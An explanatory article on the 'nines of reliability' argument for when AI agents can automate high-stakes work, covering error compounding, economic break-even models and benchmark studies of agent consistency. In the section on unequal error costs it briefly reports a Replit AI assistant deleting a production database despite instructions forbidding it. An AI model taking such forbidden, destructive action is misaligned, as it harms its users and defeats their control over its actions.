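# The nines of reliability argument about when AI can automate high-stakes work

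## What the argument claims

The nines of reliability argument is about when artificial intelligence (AI) can take over work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Engineers count reliability in nines: a system that succeeds 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. An AI model that gets nine tasks out of ten right does well on many tests. According to the argument, that model is still far from ready to approve loans or prescribe drugs unsupervised, because it would get one case in ten wrong and because improving from 90 percent to 99.9 percent and beyond takes longer than reaching 90 percent did. The argument was first developed around self-driving cars. People now apply it to AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a database.

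### What a nine is

Each nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A system with failure rate *f* has −log₁₀(*f*) nines, so one that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time has about 2.3.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 |

Percentages make the later steps look small. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.9 percentage points, but it requires eliminating nine out of every ten remaining failures.

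The number of nines also depends on the unit of work, such as a step, a task, a mile or a year. *The March of Nines*, a blog essay on The Technium, estimates that human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, which is eight nines per mile. For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, the same rate is one death in 10,000 years of driving, or four nines per year. The number also depends on which failures count. The essay estimates that drivers cause a crash with injuries about once per million miles, which is six nines per mile. Similarly, an AI agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will finish about 90 percent of its 100-step tasks if a single uncorrected slip ruins the task and the slips are independent, so it has three nines per step but one per task.

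*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on reliability, measures a 99.99 percent target for a computer service in two ways. The target allows either 52.56 minutes of outage a year or 250 errors on a day with 2.5 million requests. Google prefers to count requests because a worldwide service is nearly always up somewhere. Neither measure distinguishes mild failures from serious ones. In the handbook's example, an address book that fails to load some profile pictures has a less serious failure than one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger.

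### From telephone exchanges to Tesla

Telephone companies and computer makers used nines to measure availability, the share of time that a service is up, long before anyone applied them to AI. Five nines (99.999%), the traditional telephone target, allows about five minutes of outage a year. Chipmakers used nines to measure the purity of silicon.

A version of the argument about machine learning had appeared by December 2015 in Tesla's *Correction to article* (2015), a reply to a press story about a hacker who had built his own self-driving car. Tesla wrote that getting a machine learning system to be 99 percent correct is relatively easy, but getting it to 99.9999 percent, "where it ultimately needs to be", is vastly harder. Its example was an image classifier that recognises a dog more than 99 percent of the time but occasionally mistakes one for a potted plant, which is a serious matter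 at 70 miles per hour. Tesla had a commercial reason to say that a lone inventor could not do its job, and it gave no unit for the 99.9999 percent figure. But the reply already made the main points of the later argument, including that a demonstration on a known stretch of road proves little.

In 2022, *Humans are very reliable agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, generalized the point. It tried to explain why language and image models had advanced so fast while self-driving cars seemed stuck in testing. It proposed that benchmarks, the standard tests of machine learning, score a model's average case, while driving requires a machine to match the human worst case. On MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, the best models reach about 99.9 percent. The test can hardly measure anything better, because it has only 10,000 images and a few of them are ambiguous. For drivers, the post starts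 from the same one death per 100 million miles, assumes 100 decisions per mile, and arrives at one fatal error in ten billion decisions. It estimates that this is about five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep learning model. For cosmetic surgery, one death in 300,000 operations, with perhaps 200 chances to kill the patient in each, gives roughly one fatal error in 60 million chances.

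The post acknowledges that these estimates are rough, and they depend heavily on how many decisions are counted. Two of the driver's ten nines come only from dividing each mile into 100 decisions. Commenters objected that hardly any of those decisions are life-or-death, because a driver who drifts out of lane can steer back. Others gave part of the credit to the engineers who design roads and cars so that ordinary mistakes stay harmless. One called it unfair to compare accuracy at labelling images with success at avoiding catastrophe, since a driver who sees something strange ahead can slow down. These objections weaken the figure of one in ten billion, but the contrast between average and worst case still holds, because deaths per mile are an observed rate and a test with 10,000 questions cannot show whether a system fails once in a million.

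The version that most people now quote comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. During those years Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, spoke of a long march of nines on an earnings call. Karpathy used the phrase in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a demo that works 90 percent of the time has only its first nine, and that after that "every single nine is the same amount of work." He thought his team had got through two or three nines in about five years. He argued that the gap between demo and product is wide where failure has serious consequences. He said this applied to production software as well as driving, since one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people. He excluded casual programming, where little depends on the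 result.

The interview drew a strong reaction. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quoted a chief executive who wrote that if this did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Karpathy was less gloomy than his audience and described the remaining problems as difficult but surmountable. He was recalling his experience as an engineer, and he cited no measurements and did not say what rate his nines described.

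### The four premises

Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. High-stakes work needs very low error rates.
2. Current AI systems fall short of those rates.
3. Each further nine takes as much work, or as much time, as the last.
4. Checks and oversight cannot cheaply stand in for the missing nines.

The conclusion is that when AI can automate high-stakes work depends more on its reliability than on the hardest problem it can sometimes solve. High-stakes work means work in which the damage from one undetected error far exceeds the cost of doing the task. The premises concern separate questions that people often conflate. For example, showing that surgery needs six nines doesn't establish how long it will take to reach six nines, or whether a mediocre system with a good checker might do the job sooner.

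**Very low error rates.** Two kinds of evidence help show how low the error rate must be. One is a calculation that compares the cost of an error with the savings from automation. The other is the human baseline, which is the error rate of the people who now do the same work under the same conditions. Regulators of dangerous machinery have long had to set numerical limits on failures. For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, allows a failure with minor effects about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit tightens by two nines with each step in severity, to one in 100,000 hours for major failures, one in ten million for hazardous failures and one in a billion for catastrophic failures, which kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

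The figure of one in a billion also depends on the unit of work. It applies to each way in which an aircraft can fail catastrophically. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a looser goal of less than one accident from all systems together in ten million hours, divided among an assumed 100 such failure conditions. The target is therefore seven nines per hour for the whole aircraft and nine nines for each failure condition. The international standard IEC 61508 sets a comparable scale for industrial safety. At its strictest level, a protective function that runs continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, while one that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

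Most work does not need such high reliability. Google describes 99.9 percent as a typical promise for its business software, and it set YouTube a lower target in 2006 because new features mattered more. It also warns against adding reliability that nobody will notice, since a customer whose phone works 99 percent of the time cannot tell 99.99 percent service reliability from 99.999 percent. What counts as a "very low" failure rate therefore has to be worked out for each job, and the argument applies only to jobs that need high reliability.

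Evidence on the reliability of current systems comes from benchmark experiments and the records of deployed agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose much faster. Besides success rate, their reliability score measures whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a reworded request, and whether its confidence tracks its results. Two agents with equal accuracy can differ a good deal on these measures. For example, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its owner can identify and avoid giving it, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

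One objection is that reliability will come with capability, so the argument's distinction between them makes no practical difference. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They reply that current models are far from always right on realistic tasks. That seems right, but it leaves open how fast the gap will close, which depends on how hard each additional nine of reliability is to achieve.

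**Effort per nine.** Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work implies that much work remains after a good demo, but it is the mildest version in circulation. Under his rule, the failure rate falls exponentially with effort, and six nines take only six times as much work as one. The Technium reports a different piece of engineers' folklore, in which each nine takes ten times as much effort as the one before, so six nines take 111,111 times as much as one. Google's handbook says an increment of reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one, though it is discussing spare machines and engineers' time in online services, and does not define an increment as a nine. Trend data on AI systems and the history of driverless cars are the places to look for evidence on how much effort each nine takes.

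A constant amount of work per nine takes a constant number of months only if the effort going in each month stays the same. A field that adds people, computing power and better tools can get through its nines faster and faster. Karpathy's recollection gives between 20 and 30 months per nine, for one team on one problem. Patel objected that much of that period went into basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy was not persuaded that the models already have so much of this, because they still have many gaps, but he granted that software is far easier to change and spread than anything that operates in the physical world.

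A system needs fewer nines when a person approves its output before it takes effect (assistance, which Rabanser and colleagues call augmentation) than when the output takes effect with no human check (automation). Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability rises with the system's autonomy. In their example, an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right but fails unpredictably on the rest can still be a good help to a person but is not fit to work alone. They attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to human review.

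The argument is about automation, so someone who rejects it can answer that AI assistance is enough. That answer holds if review costs less than the work it replaces and if reviewers catch the errors. Experiments can test both conditions. There are also intermediate stages between assistance and full automation. The Technium sketches a progression for driverless cars, with invented but plausible numbers: at 90 percent reliability, each car carries a human minder; at 99 percent, the minder moves to a remote centre but still watches one car; and at 99.9 percent, one minder watches six. If deployment works like that, each added nine lowers the ratio of people to machines, and automation happens gradually rather than on a single date.

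Some ways of compensating for too few nines don't require a reviewer. In a comment on the 2022 post, a reader guessed that existing digit classifiers could reach six or seven nines if they were allowed to answer "I don't know" on the most confusing 0.2 percent of images. The post's author agreed that this might work for digits but doubted it would work for complicated tasks without heavy engineering for each one. The author had also worked on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs, where the team prevented offensive remarks by having people approve every line of dialogue in advance instead of letting the language model write its own.

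Aviation relies on substitutes more than any other field. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component may fail in flight, and it does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, so the aircraft's design has to provide nine nines of reliability but no single part does. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. The FAA treats any set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This would often be hard to show for AI agents. Many of them share training data and, as Rabanser and colleagues note, tend to fail together, so a second model checking the first may well miss its errors.

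## How low the error rate must be

The first premise of the argument, that high-stakes work needs very low error rates, can be tested with a short calculation. Suppose a firm can give a task either to a person or to an AI whose output takes effect unchecked. The person costs *H* per task and gets a fraction *q* of tasks wrong. The AI costs *c* and gets a fraction *e* wrong. Each undetected error costs *L*. On average a task costs *H* + *qL* when the person does it and *c* + *eL* when the AI does it, so the AI is cheaper when

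*e* < *q* + (*H* − *c*)/*L*

The first term on the right is the human error rate. The second is the extra error rate that the savings on labour can offset, and it shrinks as errors become more expensive. For example, suppose a task costs $50 by hand and $1 by AI, and people get it wrong 1 percent of the time.

| Cost of one error | Extra error the savings pay for | Highest tolerable AI error rate |
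|---|---|---|
| $500 | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| $50,000 | 0.098% | about 1.1% |
| $5 million | 0.00098% | almost exactly 1% |

A system that is right 90 percent of the time meets the requirement in the first row but falls far short in the other two. The requirement barely changes from the second row to the third, even though an error in the third costs a hundred times more. As the stakes rise, the tolerable error rate levels off at the human baseline. Driving needs about eight nines per mile because human drivers already manage roughly that, and the cost of a death alone would not produce that figure.

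In the third row, wages hardly matter. An AI with an error rate of 1.1 percent would lose the firm an extra $5,000 per task on average, about a hundred times what it saves on labour, while one with an error rate of 0.5 percent would gain it $25,000. The firm should choose whichever makes fewer errors, if it can tell which that is. It would need to check roughly 40,000 tasks to distinguish a 1.1 percent error rate from a 1 percent one with the usual 95 percent confidence. The AI also has to be compared with the whole human process. A firm that loses $5 million per mistake will normally have a second person check the work, so the AI has to match the error rate after that check.

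Leaving human error out of the calculation makes the required error rate much lower. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a way to work out, before deployment, which decisions in a company's workflow an agent could take alone. Its cost model includes a price for each decision by the agent, a higher price for each decision by a person, and a penalty for each error the agent makes on its own, but no penalty for human errors. With the figures above and a $5 million penalty, the agent would have to err less than about once in 100,000 decisions, which is five nines of reliability, compared with two nines when the agent is measured against a fallible person.

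### How errors add up over many steps

The error rate in the formula is per task, and most tasks take several steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any mistake makes the task fail, then a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A ten-step task succeeds 35 percent of the time if each step has a 90 percent success rate, and 90 percent of the time if each step has a 99 percent success rate. For the whole task to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step must succeed 99.9 percent of the time. If the $50 task has ten steps, the tolerable error rate of 10.8 percent becomes about 1.1 percent per step, and the tolerable error rate of 1.1 percent becomes about 0.11 percent per step.

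Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that, by the same formula, a gain in per-step accuracy that looks tiny on a short test can let an agent complete much longer tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task that the agent completes with probability *s* has about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50 percent chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99 percent per step and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. High-stakes work gets the same tenfold gain, but if the whole task must succeed 99 percent of the time, the limit rises only from one step to ten.

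Real agents break both of the formula's assumptions. First, they repair some of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents operating browsers and desktop software. The agents fixed 725 of these errors (52 percent) without help, often within a few steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, recovered from 46 percent of its errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from later that year, recovered from 66 percent. Small models do worse. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a model with eight billion parameters recovered from only 19 percent of its erroneous steps.

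Repairing half of an agent's errors halves its error rate, which adds only 0.3 of a nine. To gain a full nine, the agent has to repair 90 percent of its errors before they do harm. But over a long task, even a partial improvement can matter a good deal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs anything, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance of repairing an error at each step, about six in ten survive. The parameters are invented, but the model shows why *pⁿ* can be far too pessimistic.

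How low the error rate must be depends heavily on whether the agent notices its errors. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs on long computer tasks, in which errors surfaced a median of 17 steps after the agent made them. In one run, the agent had to repeat a user's usual lunch order. It failed to open the order history at step 3, but the mistake surfaced only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. The researchers then had agents take over such runs partway through without telling them that anything was wrong. At best, the agents noticed the error 44 percent of the time and completed the task within three attempts 25.5 percent of the time. These rates are lower than those Duan and colleagues found, partly because Hu and colleagues used only errors that the first agent had failed to undo, but those are the errors that matter for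 unattended work. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it.

The steps aren't independent either, which can raise or lower the result. Sinha and colleagues gave models the very easy task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. The larger models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the accuracy of even the best fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current systems. However, Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of repeated runs in which one unusual tool call was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point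 rise in the chance that the next call would also be unusual.

Dependence between errors can also raise the success rate. Suppose an agent gets every step right in nine out of ten tasks and every step wrong in the tenth. If each task has ten steps, the agent gets 90 percent of its steps right and completes 90 percent of its tasks, while the formula predicts that it would complete only 35 percent. Pal and Bhattacharya describe their own product-of-steps estimate as conservative when correct actions tend to cluster.

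A designer can also raise the success rate of each step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. Solving it takes just over a million moves. Their system sampled answers for each move until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, and it solved the puzzle without an error. By their formula, a lead of three votes cuts a 10 percent error rate to about 0.14 percent, provided the samples err independently and each move has only one possible wrong answer. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because it divides into tiny steps, each with one right answer.

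### One weak task limits the rest

Economists were multiplying success rates long before language models existed. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production as a series of tasks and takes its name from the part whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each worker has a quality, defined as the average share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task. The model covers mistakes that reduce the product's value as well as those that ruin it, so a quality of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Expected output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together.

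In this model, quantity cannot substitute for quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. One low-quality task also limits the value of doing the others well. If nine tasks have a quality of 99 percent and the tenth has 50 percent, the product keeps 46 percent of its value on average, and perfecting the other nine would raise that only to 50 percent.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. This focus effect can make a fairly poor machine worth using. The algebra in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the newsletter aleximas, implies that automating one task in a ten-task job raises output as long as the machine's quality is at least 39 percent of what the worker's was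 on that task. The threshold is 50 percent if the machine takes five tasks and 77 percent if it takes nine. If it takes all ten, the worker has no tasks left to spend the extra time on, so the machine has to be as good as the worker was.

Those low thresholds depend on quality rising in proportion to time, without limit, but people doing high-stakes work are often already close to perfect. A worker who gets each of ten tasks right 99 percent of the time completes the whole job 90 percent of the time. Even if handing one task to a machine made the worker flawless on the other nine, the machine would have to get its task right about 90 percent of the time for the job to succeed as often as before. The focus effect is therefore weakest in the work the nines argument is about.

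Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles, even when the machines improve smoothly. They find that a job's bottlenecks matter more than the average share of it that AI can do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy and expects large gains only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

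*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result for a weak step in the middle of a job. In its example, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. If each step is considered separately, a person should do the first two, and the job takes 35.4 units of working time in total. If the AI instead does all three and a person checks only the final output, sending it back until it is right, the total falls to 15.6. This is faster because each check takes only four units, even though the AI gets all three steps right only about one time in four.

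The model assumes that the checker catches every error and that a failed attempt does no harm. If so, low reliability only makes the work take longer. But because the AI produces so many wrong outputs, if the checker missed even 5 percent of them, about one accepted result in eight would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for draft reports but would not be for prescriptions.

### When errors do not all cost the same

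So far *L* has been a single number. In a version of Kremer's model where tasks are done in sequence, a late mistake does more damage than an early one because it destroys more finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands.

When some errors cost more than others, *eL* in the break-even formula can be replaced by a sum of each kind of error's rate multiplied by its cost. This severity-weighted error rate can reverse a comparison based on the number of mistakes. Suppose a person gets 1 percent of tasks wrong and each error costs $500, an average loss of $5 per task. An AI makes half as many errors, but one in a hundred of them costs $5 million and the rest cost $500. Its average loss is about $252 per task, far more than the $49 it saves on labour.

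For this reason Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent. They score the severity of violations separately, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. The most serious error therefore counts four times as much as a minor one, but real losses vary far more. In the example above, the most serious error costs 10,000 times as much. Rabanser and colleagues also mention an incident in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, which shows how much worse a serious error can be than a minor one.

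Averages can also mislead when one error could bankrupt the firm. For example, an AI might make a $4 million mistake, of a kind that people never make, once in 100,000 tasks. The average loss is $40 per task, less than the $49 saved, so the formula implies that the firm should use the AI. But a firm that runs 50,000 such tasks a year has a 39 percent chance of at least one such mistake each year. If it could not survive a $4 million loss, it should either insure against the mistake or not use the AI for these tasks.

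Self-repair is less useful when actions can't be undone. For example, an agent may resend a payment that seems to have failed when only the confirmation was lost. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple retries duplicated the effect in 53 percent of trials. In another benchmark, attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving system could recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. Wang and colleagues also count only 35 of the 95 failed runs in which restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough.

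The break-even error rate also depends on whose losses are counted. A firm deciding whether to automate will count the losses it bears itself, which may be a small part of the total. If an error costs $50,000 but only $500 falls on the firm, the firm's break-even error rate is 10.8 percent, compared with 1.1 percent when everyone's losses are counted. Liability law narrows the gap. Pal and Bhattacharya cite the case of Air Canada, which a tribunal held liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares.

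### Public tolerance of machine error

People may also react more strongly to a machine's mistake than to the same mistake by a person. If an AI error costs a firm ten times as much as an identical human one, through lost customers or a political backlash, then at high stakes the AI has to make a tenth as many errors as a person, which means one more nine of reliability.

In experiments, people rate a system much lower when they see it make errors. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people near driverless trains. The average rating was 95 when the AI found everyone, 66 when it missed people for understandable reasons, and 53 when the misses were hard to understand. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies with a similar pattern,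 in which people thought a model was less accurate if it failed at an easy task than if it failed at a hard one.

*Perfection Not Required?* (2021) reports that an earlier study by Dzindolet and colleagues found that people distrusted an automated system more after seeing it make errors, unless they learned why it might make them. But the explanations also led people to rely on the system when they should not have. People seem to adjust their standards to the stakes. Respondents to the survey in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) wanted considerably more accuracy from AI at work than in private life, although the survey recorded only what they said they wanted, not what they did.

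Neither the train experiments nor the survey compared a machine's error with the same error by a person. They therefore do not show that the public holds machines to a higher standard, and they do not support a multiplier of ten or any other number. The train ratings do suggest that the kind of error matters as well as the rate. An AI that matches the human error rate could still lose public support if it misses people whom any driver would have seen.

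## What benchmark experiments show about reliability

The second premise of the argument is that current AI systems make too many errors for high-stakes work. Most benchmarks provide limited evidence for this because they give an agent each task once and report only the share it completes. These scores don't show whether the agent would fail the same tasks again, or whether it can tell which ones it got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University designed their experiments to measure both.

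The researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, looks up records in a database and can issue refunds or change and cancel bookings. The researchers used 26 of its tasks. Each of the 15 models attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence.

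### How the Princeton group scored reliability

Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. The agent runs each task five times, and the task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0.36 if it passes four times, and 0.04 if it passes three times. Always failing counts as consistent because the agent's owner can then avoid those tasks. The consistency score also includes how much the agent's actions and costs vary between runs.

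The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. For example, an agent whose accuracy drops from 80 to 60 percent when the instructions are reworded scores 0.75.

The predictability score uses the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the tasks an agent gets right from those it gets wrong, and the researchers measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its errors.

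The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers reported safety separately. To measure it, they had a language model read the records and look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

### What they found

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured, which makes consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways.

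Consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and varies among them. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, though their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

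Most models still performed well when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the request caused more problems, and the size of the effect varied widely between models. This is odd, because a customer saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" is much more common than a broken database connection.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. A firm that wants to pass doubtful cases to a person needs discrimination, because with calibration alone it can estimate how many errors to expect but not which cases contain them. The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Serious violations were rare, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

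These scores don't measure failure rates. Accuracy rose faster than they did, and higher accuracy adds nines on its own. An agent whose success rate rises from 60 to 90 percent fails a quarter as often, a gain of 0.6 nines, even if its consistency barely changes. The experiments support the second premise with evidence that one success is a poor guide to the next attempt.

The study covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results) for each. Reliability could be quite different with other scaffolds. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero wherever they could. If an agent needs some randomness to do its best work, it may be less consistent in practice than it was in the tests. The safety results depend on the language model that judged them. The newest models in the study,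 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

Rabanser and colleagues also reply to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They argue that models will keep making errors for the foreseeable future because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. That may be true in research, but a job such as applying an airline's refund policy does not get harder when someone publishes a harder benchmark. On a fixed job, rising accuracy will eventually make an agent more consistent too. By the researchers' own formula, an agent that passes every task 99 percent of the time scores about 0.96 for consistency over many runs. Separate reliability scores are therefore most informative for agents that still fail often, and they add little for an agent with three or four nines.

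### Why high nines are hard to measure

A perfect result in these experiments would not have shown that an agent was ready for high-stakes work. If a system fails with probability *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*f*. So after *n* trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

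| Failure rate to rule out | Nines | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 3 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 4 | about 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 6 | about 3 million |

The 26 airline tasks, run five times each, give 130 trials per model. If all 130 succeeded, that would rule out only failure rates above 2.3 percent, and the evidence would actually be weaker because five attempts at the same task are not independent. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to show three nines to about 4,700. Strictly speaking, the count has to start again whenever the developer replaces the model.

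Running that many trials is easier when the results are easy to grade. Few jobs are as easy to check as the Towers of Hanoi, where a program can grade each move instantly. Meyerson and colleagues' system made just over a million moves in that puzzle without an error, which shows that its error rate there was below about three in a million.

The trials also have to resemble the real work, including its rare cases. Pal and Bhattacharya analysed about 1.6 million events in a multinational company's purchasing records. They grouped decisions by the situation, including the order's value and whether a person or a computer was acting, and by the next step. About 12.5 percent of decisions belonged to combinations that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, too few to establish three nines for any one of them. If an agent made no mistakes in the common combinations but erred 1 percent of the time in the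 rare ones, its overall error rate would be about 0.125 percent, above the 0.1 percent that three nines allows.

Aviation faced an extreme version of this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how anyone could show that a program meets a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

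Littlewood and Strigini also examined how much a tester can conclude from watching a system run without failing. Suppose the tester starts with no idea of the system's failure rate and then sees it run for *t₀* hours without failing. On a standard calculation, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*), so after one year without failure, the chance of a second is only a half. Other evidence, such as mathematical proofs about the program or the record of similar systems, can strengthen the case, but they concluded that it falls far short of supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. A program might be that reliable without anyone being able to demonstrate it. Their result matters most for work that needs six nines or more, because a business with plenty of past cases and a cheap way to grade them can test for two or three.

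Wrong answer keys also limit how much reliability a benchmark can show. If 1 percent of a benchmark's answers are wrong, an agent that does everything correctly will score at most 99 percent, so the benchmark cannot show more than two nines. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks had errors, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found that agents were significantly more accurate on these tasks than on the full set. Calibration was better too, because the faulty tasks had counted some confident, correct answers as wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks do not explain why agents gave different results on different runs.

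Such flaws are common. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assessed four benchmarks and rated three of them flawed (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Testers can correct some of the resulting errors by checking each apparent failure by hand, which is manageable when an agent fails only ten tasks in 3,000. These checks will not catch wrong answers that a faulty key marks as correct.

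### How often clients and experts accept the work

These measurement problems matter less when an agent fails often, since a few hundred tasks are enough to show that it is far below two nines. Agents still fail often on long professional projects. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives agents real freelance jobs to do from start to finish. Human evaluators compare the result with a paid professional's work, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The agent passes if a paying client would accept its work as at least as good. The July 2026 version had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took professionals 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese-language report 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

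The best score on the index rose from 2.5 percent at its launch in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic published a comparison in which its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The best success rate therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Measured in nines, it rose only from 0.01 to 0.23, because the best agent still fails on 59 percent of projects.

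The scores depend on the test setup as well as the model. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, agents in the July tests had up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5, the leader at that time, could spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

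An agent can fail on the index without making an undetected error. For example, a client who receives an unusable floor plan will probably notice and refuse to pay for it. The index also compares each agent with one professional's finished work. A second freelancer given the same brief would not always match that work, so people would also score below 100 percent, and the index overstates how far agents are behind them. This is unlikely to account for most of the gap between 41 percent and a professional's success rate, but measuring how much of the gap remains would require giving the same projects to more freelancers.

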